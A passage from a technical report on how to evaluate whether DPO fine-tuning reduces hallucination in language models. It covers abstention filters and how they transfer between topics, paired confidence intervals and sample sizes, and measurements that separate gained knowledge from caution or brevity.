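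Caution may not carry over to other topics. Moon built a filter that converts a model's confidence in an answer into a probability of being right and withholds the answer if that probability is below a threshold. He fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied it to PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the filter let through answers to 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had withheld them all. When he fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious but still useful at a threshold of 50%. A model that has learned from DPO when to abstain could also answer when it should abstain on unfamiliar topics.

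A broader test would include at least one subject and one format that the training pairs don't cover. It should also include well-known and obscure facts, as Moon did by drawing 50 PopQA questions from each tenth of the popularity scale. Questions with no answer are useful too, because the right response to them is to abstain.

### What 200 questions can detect

Even a well-designed test can miss an improvement if it is small. When both models answer the same n questions, the informative ones are those on which only one of them hallucinates. Let a be the number on which only the original model hallucinates, and b the number on which only the tuned model does. The fall in the hallucination rate and its standard error are

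$$d = \frac{a-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the original model hallucinates on 40 of 200 questions and the tuned model on 30. Both hallucinate on 18 of the same questions, which leaves 22 where only the original model does (a) and 12 where only the tuned model does (b). The hallucination rate falls by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 10.7 points. The number of hallucinations fell by a quarter, but the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

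Pairing the answers gives a smaller standard error than the 3.8 points that would come from treating the two sets as unrelated. The table's figures apply if the models continue to differ on 17% of questions. The last column gives the size of fall that a test would detect four times out of five.

| Questions | 95% interval (points) | Detectable fall (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | ± 5.7 | 8.0 |
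| 500 | ± 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | ± 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 4,326 (all of SimpleQA) | ± 1.2 | 1.8 |

Counting each claim in a long answer as a separate data point overstates the sample size. Claims in the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, because the model is more accurate about some people than others. Tian and colleagues' test covered 59 people, so it has 59 independent units, however many claims the biographies contain. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole answers instead of single claims when calculating the confidence interval.

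The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Another DPO run could give a different result, as Altaf's second run did. Repeating the training with two or three seeds gives at least a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

A fall in hallucination after DPO could come from new knowledge, better use of existing knowledge, more caution or shorter answers. Taking four measurements before and after training would help considerably in telling these causes apart. The table shows the result each measurement should give if only one of the causes were present.

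| Measurement | New knowledge | Better use of knowledge | Caution | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the model must answer, on facts in the training pairs | Rises | Rises | No change | No change |
| Accuracy when the model must answer, on facts absent from the pairs | No change | Rises | No change | No change |
| Abstention rate when the model may abstain | Little change | Little change | Rises | No change |
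| False claims among the first 12 claims of each long answer | Fall on trained facts | Fall | Fall if the model omits doubtful claims | No change |

The two accuracy tests depend on knowing which facts the training answers contained. DPO can't have taught the model a fact that wasn't in the training pairs, so apart from lucky guesses, a gain on such facts must come from better use of existing knowledge. For facts that were in the pairs, the developer can sample the original model's answer to each question 20 or more times. If some samples were right, training probably made existing knowledge easier to use. If none were, it is more likely that training taught the model the fact, though the original model may have given the right answer too rarely to show up in the samples.

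Questions about trained facts should use new wording, so the model can't answer by repeating a memorised sentence. Accuracy tests must prompt the model for its best guess, and the developer should check that it gives one. When the model may abstain, the developer should record each question's outcome before and after training, which gives the error rate at equal coverage and shows whether the model withholds right answers or wrong ones. For long answers, the developer should report the total numbers of correct and false claims alongside the count for the first 12 claims, because a brief answer can be accurate and still omit most of what the reader wanted.

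All four measurements need the same prompts and decoding settings for both models, since greedy decoding can hide or exaggerate a small change in probabilities. They also need a checker that was not used to make the preference pairs, a blind human check of some answers from each model, and paired confidence intervals.
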